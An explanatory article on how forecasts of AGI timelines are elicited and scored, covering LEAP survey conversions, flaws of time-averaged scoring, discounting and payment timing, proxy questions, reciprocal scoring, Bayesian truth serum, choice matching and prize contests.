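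LEAP's experts gave a median 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens by then, their median year for it was 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065). The overall median, meaning the year by which the chance of agreement reaches 50%, is the 62.5th percentile of this conditional answer, because 50% divided by 80% is 62.5%.

That percentile lies halfway between the 50th (2050) and the 75th (2065). If the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall median is 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the headline. By the same method, the overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042. It reaches 75% at almost the 94th percentile of the conditional answer, and the published quartiles show only that this year falls between 2065 and 2100.

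These conversions treat the medians as if they all came from one expert, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 50%. Multiplying medians works if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest. That may be roughly true of LEAP's panel, but the institute could avoid relying on this assumption by calculating each expert's overall distribution and then taking medians.

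An organiser must also decide how to treat the second answer if the condition fails. Organisers usually void it, so that nobody gains or loses from the years they gave. Forecasters then do best by reporting their honest conditional belief, because the answer is scored only if AGI arrives before 2100. If the organiser instead recorded "not before 2100" as the year 2100 and scored the quartiles anyway, the same expert would do best by answering 2057 or 2058. The institute's post gives no rule for this case, so experts cannot tell from it which answer the score rewards.

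Voiding also gives sceptics less incentive to answer carefully. An expert who gives AGI a 5% chance before 2100 expects the second answer, the year, to count only one time in 20. A careless year therefore worsens that expert's expected score by only a twentieth as much as it would for someone certain that AGI will arrive by then. A median that weights everyone equally still gives the careless year as much influence as a careful one.

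Under the log score, a forecaster earns the same total from two separate questions as from one complete distribution. If f is the conditional density at the actual date, the complete distribution scores ln(0.8 × f), which equals ln 0.8 + ln f, the sum of the scores on the two questions. Metaculus asks for the complete distribution. In August 2025, its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032, quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, and 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Readers don't have to convert that median, because it already includes the chance that AGI comes very late or never.

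### Questions that can end early

The question "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes at any time, but it can resolve no only at the end. This matters on platforms where people update their forecasts and the organiser averages their scores over time.

In Metaculus's example of such an average, a question stays open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster gives 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The first day counts as zero because the forecaster had not yet joined, and the 70% forecast counts twice because it stood for two days.

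Now suppose a question can last two years. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive at the end of the first year, a 20% chance at the end of the second, and a 60% chance that it won't arrive by then. The honest forecast is 40% during the first year. If that year passes without AGI, the forecast falls to 25%, because 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points are on the second year.

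If the organiser averages scores only up to resolution, the first-year forecast makes up the whole score when AGI arrives at the end of the first year and half the score otherwise. Multiplying each outcome's chance by that weight gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.3 for yes and 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 for no, so the best first-year report is 50%. If each year instead has a fixed weight of one half, yes gets 0.4 × ½ = 0.2 and no still gets 0.3. The best report is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40%, the true probability.

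| First-year report | Expected Brier score, average up to resolution | Expected Brier score, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the true belief) | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.200 |

Both rows assume an honest forecast of 25% in the second year, and lower scores are better. The Brier score is proper for each individual forecast here, so exaggerating improves the score only because of the averaging.

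The distortion can be much larger on a longer question. Suppose the question lasts ten years and AGI, if it hasn't arrived already, has a 5% chance of arriving in each year. The true chance over the whole period is 40%. If the organiser averages scores only up to resolution, the best report in the first year is about 69%.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was using at the time. CSET-Foretell and other sites built on software from Cultivate Labs had it too. Their main example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then it never will, but the question stays open for a year. The opening forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens and only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't, so the best opening report is

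0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

More generally, suppose the true chance is p and, if the event doesn't happen, the opening forecast counts for a share w of the full period. The best report is then p/(p + (1 − p)w). For example, a forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of the event happening in the first half of a question's period should report 75% to get the best expected score. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate a best report of 99.86%. The formula gives about 88%, so they seem to have entered 1% as 1 by mistake. Even at 88%, the site would have rewarded someone for calling a very unlikely event very likely.

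Their evidence that forecasters responded to this incentive is much weaker. They point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The consensus started high and fell in a way that fits the incentive, but the crowd may just have overestimated the chance that he would leave. Sempere and Lawsen don't think people exploited the rule deliberately. They suggest that forecasters learn from their scores, and that those who happen to start high rise in the rankings.

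Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during a forecasting programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's own platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule, but it also recruited superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, so the flawed rule affected who received that title. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect on the original project's record was modest. They estimate that the flaw could have given the project an advantage of 10–20%, compared with its reported lead of 35–72% over other research teams.

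They propose dividing by the scheduled length of the question instead of the time it stayed open. A forecast that stands for the first tenth of the scheduled period then counts for a tenth of the score, whether or not the question ends early. Metaculus does the same by recording scores of zero from the resolution until the scheduled closing date. Its example is a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

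New users often wonder why a correct forecast earned them so few points. The reason is that a forecast's score is scaled by the fraction of the question's planned lifetime during which it stood. The weaker AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and was set to close on 1 January 2200. Suppose someone makes a forecast in January 2026 that would score +100, and the milestone arrives five years later. That forecast stood for five of the question's 180 years, so it earns 100 × 5/180, or about 2.8 points. The same forecast on a one-year question that ran to its end would earn 100 points. The scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on both questions, but the reward for working on the AGI question is 36 times smaller.

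An organiser could avoid this without bringing back the old flaw. As Metaculus notes, the weights don't have to be equal as long as the organiser fixes them in advance. If each of the 180 years counted 10% less than the one before, the first five would carry about 41% of the total weight instead of 2.8%. A panel such as LEAP can avoid time-averaging because it collects one answer at a time and can score each answer once.

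A leaderboard can give forecasters a reason to misreport even if every score on it is proper. In 2030, the only "AGI by 2040" questions with final scores will be those that resolved yes. Forecasters who care about their rank in 2030 therefore have an incentive to report a high chance, because a no can't lower their rank until 2040.

### What a payment is worth after AGI

Forecasters can also do this weighting themselves. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster from the top 1% of CSET-Foretell on a question about antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. The question could soon resolve yes and earn points, but a no was likely to take five years. By then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

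The same reasoning applies to money. Let p be a forecaster's true chance that AGI will arrive by the deadline. Let u1 be the value to the forecaster of an extra dollar paid if AGI has arrived, and u0 the value of a dollar paid if it hasn't. If S₁(r) and S₀(r) are the payments for reporting r in the two cases, the forecaster wants to maximise

p·u1·S₁(r) + (1 − p)·u0·S₀(r)

Dividing this by p·u1 + (1 − p)·u0 doesn't change which r is best, and it turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to one. The forecaster therefore behaves like an honest person whose belief is

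p·u1/(p·u1 + (1 − p)·u0)

and under any strictly proper rule, that is the best report. In terms of odds, the true odds are multiplied by u1/u0. A forecaster who believes 40% has odds of 2 to 3. If money is worth half as much after AGI, the odds become 1 to 3 and the best report is 25%.

People disagree about whether money would be worth less after AGI. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra hundred dollars will matter little. If it takes away people's wages, the money could matter more than it does now. A forecaster who expects money to be worth twice as much should report 57%. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone gets no benefit from a payment afterwards, so their best report is 0%, however likely they think AGI is.

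An organiser who knew u1/u0 could correct the answers. If a forecaster expects money to be worth half as much after AGI, a report of 25% means a belief of 40%. But forecasters expect different ratios, and they could misstate the ratio too if asked for it.

Delay can push reports in the opposite direction. If the organiser pays as soon as a question resolves, the reward for a correct yes comes earlier than the reward for a correct no, and most people prefer money sooner. Suppose a yes would pay seven years earlier on average, and a forecaster discounts future money at 5% a year. A dollar paid for a no is then worth 71% as much as a dollar paid for a yes, and a forecaster who believes the probability of a yes is 40% does best by reporting 48%. This could partly offset the effect of a fall in the value of money after AGI, but the two effects would cancel only by luck.

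For a question about the date itself, discounting can move the reported median by more than a decade. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 3% annual chance of arriving, which puts the median about 23 years away. The organiser will pay the forecaster on the day AGI arrives, according to the log score. If the forecaster also discounts money at 3% a year, they maximise the expected value of that payment by reporting the distribution for a 6% annual chance, which has a median less than 12 years away. Counting from the end of 2026, the forecaster believes the median is about 2049 but reports 2038.

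The organiser can remove this distortion by paying everyone on the same date, whatever happens, but the delay weakens the incentive to report honestly. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026, and $100 paid in 2100 is worth less than $3. Under the Brier payment described earlier, a report 20 percentage points away from the belief costs the expert $4 on average. In 2026 terms, that loss is about $1.24 if payment is in 2050 and 11 cents if it is in 2100. Paying on a fixed date also doesn't correct for a change in the value of money after AGI.

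### Bets that pay first

A bet can avoid payments after AGI by letting the person who expects AGI soon take the money first. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within ten years and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Ben gives Ann $100 now. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, Ann pays him back a larger sum, and if it has, she pays nothing.

Both discount at 5% a year, so a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents to them now. Ann thinks there is a 40% chance she will repay, so she gains if the repayment is below about $407. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance she will repay, so he gains if the repayment is above about $181. Any repayment between those amounts suits both, and neither has to decide what money would be worth after AGI.

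If Ann accepts a repayment of $300, we learn only that she thinks AGI has at least a 46% chance. An organiser could learn more by raising the repayment until she refuses, but would need to know her discount rate to calculate her probability. Ben also takes the risk that Ann won't have the money in ten years, and he will ask for a larger repayment if he doubts that she will.

An ordinary loan can also make the bet pointless. If Ann can borrow $100 at 5%, she will owe about $163 after ten years, which is less than Ben's minimum of $181. She would have to repay the bank even if AGI arrived, but that won't matter to her if she thinks money will then be worthless. In that case, she should take the loan and refuse the bet, so a refusal doesn't prove that her public forecast is insincere.

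### Short-term questions as proxies

Organisers can pay sooner if they score questions that resolve sooner. In its spring survey, LEAP asked about a METR measure of how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

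A score on this question doesn't directly reward honesty about AGI. An expert can give a careful answer about METR's measure and a political one about 2050 without lowering their score on the first. The short-term question is a useful proxy only if its outcome is evidence of when AGI will arrive, or if the people who answer it well are also better at forecasting AGI.

The organiser can test the first condition by asking forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2040 under each possible outcome of the proxy. Suppose a forecaster gives the proxy event a 50% chance, and puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% if the event happens and 20% if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2040 is then 40%, and learning the proxy's outcome would move it by 20 percentage points. If the two numbers are 41% and 39%, the outcome would move it by only 1 point, however quickly and clearly the proxy resolves.

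The second condition is that people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the proxy. LEAP's question about the end of 2026 does poorly here, because the three groups' medians are within half an hour of one another. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would reach eight hours at the same success rate, and the medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. That question separates the groups much better, but the organiser may have to wait years to score it. The quickest proxies may often separate people poorly, since those with very different long-range views can still agree about the next few months.

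News can also spoil a quick proxy. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and late respondents could look it up. Employees of AI companies may know such results even earlier. A good score might then reflect access to the latest information, which is of little help in forecasting 2050.

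People who are good at extrapolating a benchmark may not be good at forecasting LEAP's AGI question. AI could keep completing longer software tasks but remain too expensive, fail in a few occupations, or meet the definition without convincing most of the panel. An organiser who relies on proxies should therefore include questions about cost and about work outside software, and check whether people who do well on one kind of question also do well on the others.

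The organiser can also use the two conditional answers to check a forecaster's consistency before anything resolves. In the example above, they imply an overall chance of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, so a forecaster who separately reports 55% for AGI by 2040 has made an error or isn't being candid. The organiser can point this out and ask for a correction. A forecaster who wants to exaggerate can still pass the check by raising the conditional answers as well.

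## Settling questions by what other forecasters say

An organiser who can't wait for AGI, or can't find a test that everyone accepts, can use a panel's answers in place of the outcome. There are three ways to do this.

| Arrangement | What stands in for the outcome | When scores are available |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a vote | The panel's vote on a fixed later date | After the vote |
| Dynamic resolution | The panel's best estimate, on the resolution date, of a fact for which no good data exist | After the resolution date |
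| Intersubjective scoring | Other forecasters' answers to the same question today | Within days |

Some questions, such as LEAP's AGI question, ask forecasters to predict how a panel will vote. The vote is a real event, so a proper scoring rule works on it as it would on an election. Dynamic resolution involves an equally long wait, but its question is about the world, and the panel only fills a gap in the data. A panel in 2030 should know much more about 2030 than forecasters did in 2025. Intersubjective scoring avoids the wait, but its scores never depend on what happens.

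Murphy and colleagues did not use intersubjective resolution in LEAP's first three waves. Public data will settle the first wave's questions on a mathematics benchmark, self-driving taxis and jobs. If the data are missing, the institute will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. The panel will vote in December 2030 to settle a question on the general speed of AI progress. The institute will never resolve a question on how AI will compare with inventions such as electricity, because it considers the question inherently subjective. The second and third waves added more panel votes on AI's weaknesses and the barriers to its adoption.

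In November 2025 the institute was still running experiments to choose an intersubjective metric, and it named reciprocal scoring and choice matching as candidates. It does not seem to have announced a choice since. It will need one by December 2030, because it has told panellists that such a metric will give them a reason to vote honestly.

### The "rapid progress" question

The question on general progress describes three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finish years of research in days, weeks or months, and match or beat every freelance software engineer. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. On average, the experts predicted that 23% will choose the rapid one.

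The first release of the paper reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Critics objected that the panel had answered a different question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress has been rapid, and with 20% probability if it hasn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

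0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.361

or 36%. The bias towards "rapid" explains only part of the increase. If the panel errs 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28%, because there are more opportunities to call slower progress rapid than the reverse.

LEAP asked for the share of the panel that would vote a certain way, not the chance of a verdict. Suppose a panel has 57 members, of whom 49 will vote "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 13 will do so if it hasn't. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance expects 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 votes, or 37% of the panel. The median is 13 votes, or 23%, because that outcome has a 77% chance. (The critic who devised the example gave 35% and 20%, which don't quite match these votes.) LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error, which rewards the mean, so the expert should answer 37%.

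On the same assumptions, an expert certain that progress would not be rapid should answer 13 out of 57, or 23%. The published average could therefore come from experts who give rapid progress no chance, or from experts who give it a 23% chance and expect a unanimous, correct panel. The answers alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The scenarios are about three pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The institute had already dropped another question, on AI in schools, because forecasters understood it in opposing ways. If some panellists gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave a share of votes, the 23% averages answers to two different questions.

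The institute corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the format with the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that Bob's forecast of his colleagues' votes is still useful, and that the institute can reward him for getting it right. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

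He is right that the institute can score a vote and can't score Bob's opinion of the world. But the vote forecast alone doesn't tell readers how likely experts think rapid progress is. The institute could have asked each expert for both numbers, and for the share of "rapid" votes they expect if progress is rapid and if it isn't. In the example, the vote forecast would be 37% and the two conditional shares would be 86% and 23%, which imply a belief of (37 − 23)/(86 − 23), or about 22%. The gap from the actual belief of 23% is due to rounding. However, the institute couldn't fully score the two conditional answers, because only the panel will decide whether progress was in fact rapid.

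Forecasters also had to guess who would vote. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the 339 experts in the paper are 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. The difference may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the expert groups' forecasts.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

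The hope is that each forecaster will assume the others are good forecasters who will look for the right answer, and will look for it too as the best way to predict theirs. If everyone does this, nobody can gain by doing something else, so honesty is an equilibrium, but there can be others. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize.

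Karger and colleagues remove the two lazy equilibria by further assuming that Anna always works hard, that the others know someone like her is taking part, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too. Karger and colleagues say this holds even with a million forecasters.

That argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. The rule they recommend in practice measures the distance from the other team's median, and one person like Anna is not enough to change that median. If 11 members of a 12-person team answer 100 million and Anna answers 500 million, the median is still 100 million, and the other team does best by predicting it. At least half of each team would have to answer as Anna does for the median to move.

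They also give a model with no lazy option. A forecaster loses

a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)² + C(e)

where f is the forecast, θ the truth, m the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) the cost of effort e. The number a measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and b is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what they expect the others to say:

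f = (a·E[θ] + b·E[m])/(a + b)

The model assumes that each forecaster's only information about θ is one unbiased piece of private evidence. That evidence is then their best guess of both θ and the others' average, so they report it honestly. A larger prize makes them work harder for better evidence.

People who forecast AGI, however, have all seen the published dates. Suppose everyone starts from 2050, one expert's private evidence points to 2034, and the two dates deserve equal weight. The expert's honest estimate is then 2042. But the expert knows that the other forecasters also start from 2050 and expect everyone else to stay near it. Solving the model with this shared starting point gives the following reports.

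| What the forecaster cares about | Best report |
|---|---|
| Only the truth | 2042 |
| The truth and the prize equally | 2045 |
| The prize nine times as much as the truth | 2049 |
| Only the prize | 2050 |

In the last case, the forecasts no longer reflect the private evidence. Any other date would also be stable if everyone expected everyone else to give it, but 2050 is the obvious choice. A larger prize may therefore lead forecasters to do more research but make them less willing to report what they found. Waggoner and Chen, whom Karger and colleagues cite, analyzed a similar game and found that paying people to agree leads them to report what is common knowledge among them.

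Karger and colleagues suggest dealing with private information by using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language but works badly for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which the other team may have no way to find. Some LEAP members already skip questions because they have inside information.

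Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group. The organiser can make that harder by keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring their discussions, or scoring each person against several teams.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

For their first study, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who, for example, rushed or failed attention checks. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, the oil price, temperatures and the number of earthquakes. They gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th.

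Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, measured by what the researchers called a Brier score. A second, the reciprocal group, competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win $100 only in a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters answered separately and competed on accuracy.

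The errors below are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. They are all negative because a few very bad forecasts raised that average.

| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
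| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the error of the median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no accuracy incentive (p = 0.001). But the reported standard errors don't rule out a difference between the two scoring methods. The reciprocal group could have done up to about 0.15 worse than the group scored on outcomes, which is most of the 0.19 by which that group beat the control group.

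On the second measure the reciprocal group did significantly worse (p = 0.03), but the measure is flawed. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so on average a person does best by entering the same number for all five percentiles. The group scored on outcomes gave narrower typical ranges than the reciprocal group on eight questions and equally wide ones on the other two, so its lead may come from narrower ranges rather than better knowledge.

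A more serious limit is that the scoring in this study went only one way. The reciprocal group predicted the superforecasters' answers, while the superforecasters tried to predict reality, with money at stake, so no one could win by having both groups settle on the same convenient number. The study shows that people work hard and forecast fairly well when they have to predict an honest panel, but not that a panel stays honest when its members are paid only for predicting another panel.

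The second study did use two teams that predicted each other's forecasts. In summer 2020, two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the death toll. They had two weeks, and they earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But both teams could have drawn on the same published models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the policy they ranked as the best single one, a three-week stay-at-home order.

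Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died, a number between the forecasters' 75th and 95th percentiles. Their median for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months.

Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about whether they had always reported their exact beliefs. Twelve said they had, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average gap between belief and report at about 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But the seven were more than a third of the respondents, and the forecasters had been chosen for their skill and good faith.

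### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for two things: their own answer to a multiple-choice question, and the share of people they expect to choose each answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Someone who chose answer k scores

ln(xₖ/ȳₖ) + λ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who chose k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term scores the person's own predictions yⱼ. It is zero if they are perfect and negative otherwise. The organiser sets its weight λ.

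The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose LEAP asked whether AGI is more likely than not by 2040. Everyone thinks it equally likely that 60% of experts privately believe yes or that only 20% do. An expert who believes yes takes that as a sign that the yes camp is large, and expects it to be 50% of the panel. An expert who believes no expects 33%. Each camp therefore expects the other to underestimate it, which makes its own answer the better bet. In a large panel of otherwise honest people, the first term of the score has these expected values:

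| True opinion | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | +0.05 |

The result holds only if the panel is so large that one answer hardly changes the totals, and if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and their beliefs then differ only because of their own opinions. AI experts may not meet the second condition. Suppose an expert who expects AGI soon thinks that 20% of colleagues agree, but that most of them would guess 30%. This expert expects to score ln(20/30) = −0.41 for an honest yes and ln(80/70) = +0.13 for a false no.

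There are also dishonest equilibria. If everyone chose an answer by tossing a coin and predicted a 50–50 split, every answer would score zero and nobody could gain by changing theirs. Honest answers score higher than this on average if λ is below 1, so a panel has some reason to prefer honesty. If everyone gave the opposite of their opinion and expected others to do the same, they would score as well as honest people, although it is hard to see how a panel would come to do this.

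Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But it rewards people for revealing their opinion, whether or not that opinion is well informed. It also works on a choice between categories, so an organiser could ask which decade is the most likely for AGI, but would not get a probability for each decade without many more categories and a much larger panel.

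### Choice matching

In choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019, people also give an answer and predict everyone's answers. Part of each person's score depends on how well they predicted, and the rest depends on how well others who chose the same answer predicted.

In the AGI example, people who believe yes predict a 50% share and people who believe no predict 33%. An expert in the yes camp thinks 50% is the better prediction and so wants to share the score of the people who made it. With squared error, this expert expects a penalty of 0.030 if matched with the yes camp and 0.058 if matched with the no camp. An expert in the no camp expects penalties of 0.063 and 0.036, respectively, so both experts do best by giving their true answer.

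The method again assumes a common starting point, and it works only if the two camps make different predictions. If both camps have read the same survey and predict the same split, a person's score doesn't depend on which camp they join, so the incentive to answer honestly disappears. The method does avoid the truth serum's logarithms of shares, which are undefined when nobody chooses one of the answers.

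If every forecaster answers yes and predicts that everyone else will too, all the predictions are exactly right. A forecaster who answers no has nobody to be matched with, so the organiser needs a rule for scoring lone answers. Unless that rule is generous, no forecaster gains by leaving the false consensus.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed a market in 2023 that pays traders according to its own final forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current probability and may change it. After each trade the market closes with some fixed chance, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser then scores the earlier traders as if the final probability were the outcome. If a trader moves the forecast from s to r and the final forecast is q, the payment is

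q ln(r/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

The last few traders get a flat fee, because no later forecast exists to score them against.

Suppose the market stands at 30% and a trader thinks the probability is 40%. If later traders are honest and better informed, the trader can't predict which way they will move the forecast from 40%, so the expected final value is also 40%. Reporting 40% then gives the highest expected payment, about 0.023. The final forecast works as a substitute for the outcome because it should contain everything the earlier traders knew and more.

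This works only if traders share a common starting point and interpret one another's trades correctly. The last traders also need enough information of their own. If they just copied the current forecast, an earlier trader could set the final forecast and be paid for it. The flat fee gives the last traders no reason to lie, but it also gives them no reason to do research.

Keeping the opening forecast is another equilibrium. Suppose the organiser opens the market at 30% and every later trader will return the probability to 30%. A trader who believes 40% then expects to lose about 0.022 by moving it to 40%, and does better to leave it alone, so the market closes at 30%.

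### Using other people's answers for distant dates

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call intersubjective metrics a "silver standard", with real outcomes as the gold standard. They want organisers to trust the metrics only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. They also suggest pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks a team to predict another team's forecast, so that a team forecasting 2050 learns within days how well it did on the reciprocal question.

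Forecasters learn about one another from this kind of fast feedback, but the whole panel can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to reach 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. A forecaster who had predicted the panel's median exactly would have received the top reciprocal score, even though the median was years too late. The institute found the mistake only because it had chosen a question with a measurable outcome.

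Intersubjective scores may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for settling questions. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that measuring how similar people's forecasts are to their peers' can identify talented forecasters before any outcomes are known. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores for predicting the crowd's forecasts have been almost as good at evaluating forecasters as scores based on results. These methods can work only if the crowd is fairly accurate, and nobody knows whether it is for AGI. If a panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050, an expert who correctly expects it in 2032 would look like a poor forecaster until then.

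An organiser could ask that expert for two dates, their own and the one they expect from the panel. The gap between them would show how far the expert disagrees with colleagues, which a single reciprocal forecast hides. But only the expert's prediction of the panel's date could be scored quickly. Their own date would be scored only once AGI arrived, or left unscored like an answer in an ordinary survey.

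## Turning scores into pay and prizes

Once a question has resolved, the organiser must decide how to reward each forecaster's score. A proper score remains incentive-compatible if the payment rises in proportion to it and the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payment but not how much it varies. Most forecasting contests don't pay in proportion to scores, and many people aren't risk-neutral.

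### Paying in proportion to the score

Suppose the organiser pays a + b × S, where a is a fixed fee, b is a fixed positive number and S is a proper score (higher is better). The expected payment is a plus b times the expected score, so the report with the highest expected score also has the highest expected payment. The same is true if the organiser pays each forecaster their own score minus the others' average, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Like Peer scores, these payments add up to zero, so an organiser who adds a fixed fee knows the total cost in advance.

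Paying experts according to their scores is an expensive way to encourage honesty. If 339 experts each have $100 riding on a Brier score, one question could cost the organiser $33,900, yet an expert who misreports by 20 percentage points loses only $4 on average. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that organisations rarely pay forecasters their scores outside laboratories. A single large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer.

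### A prize for the best score

Suppose two forecasters compete for one prize, and both believe a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving. If both report 70%, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the milestone arrives, and so has a 70% chance of the prize. The other then has a reason to report 72%, and so on up to 100%, where they tie again. Neither gains by going back to a lower number, because they would then win only if the milestone didn't arrive. The organiser receives two forecasts of 100%, and would have received the same from two people who believed 55%.

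In a larger contest, some forecasters do better by betting on the unlikely outcome. Suppose 100 forecasters all think an event has a 10% chance of happening. If ten report 100% and 90 report 0%, each has a 1% chance of winning the prize, and nobody can improve on that by changing only their own report. The average report is 10%, which matches what they believe, but the median is 0%. This would badly mislead an organiser who publishes medians, as LEAP mostly does.

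Prizes also distort the dates that forecasters report. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with three forecasters that carries over to timelines. Suppose all three think AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070, and the closest answer wins. If all three report their median of 2050, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them reports 2049 instead, that forecaster's chance rises to about 49%, because 2049 is the closest answer whenever AGI arrives before the middle of that year.

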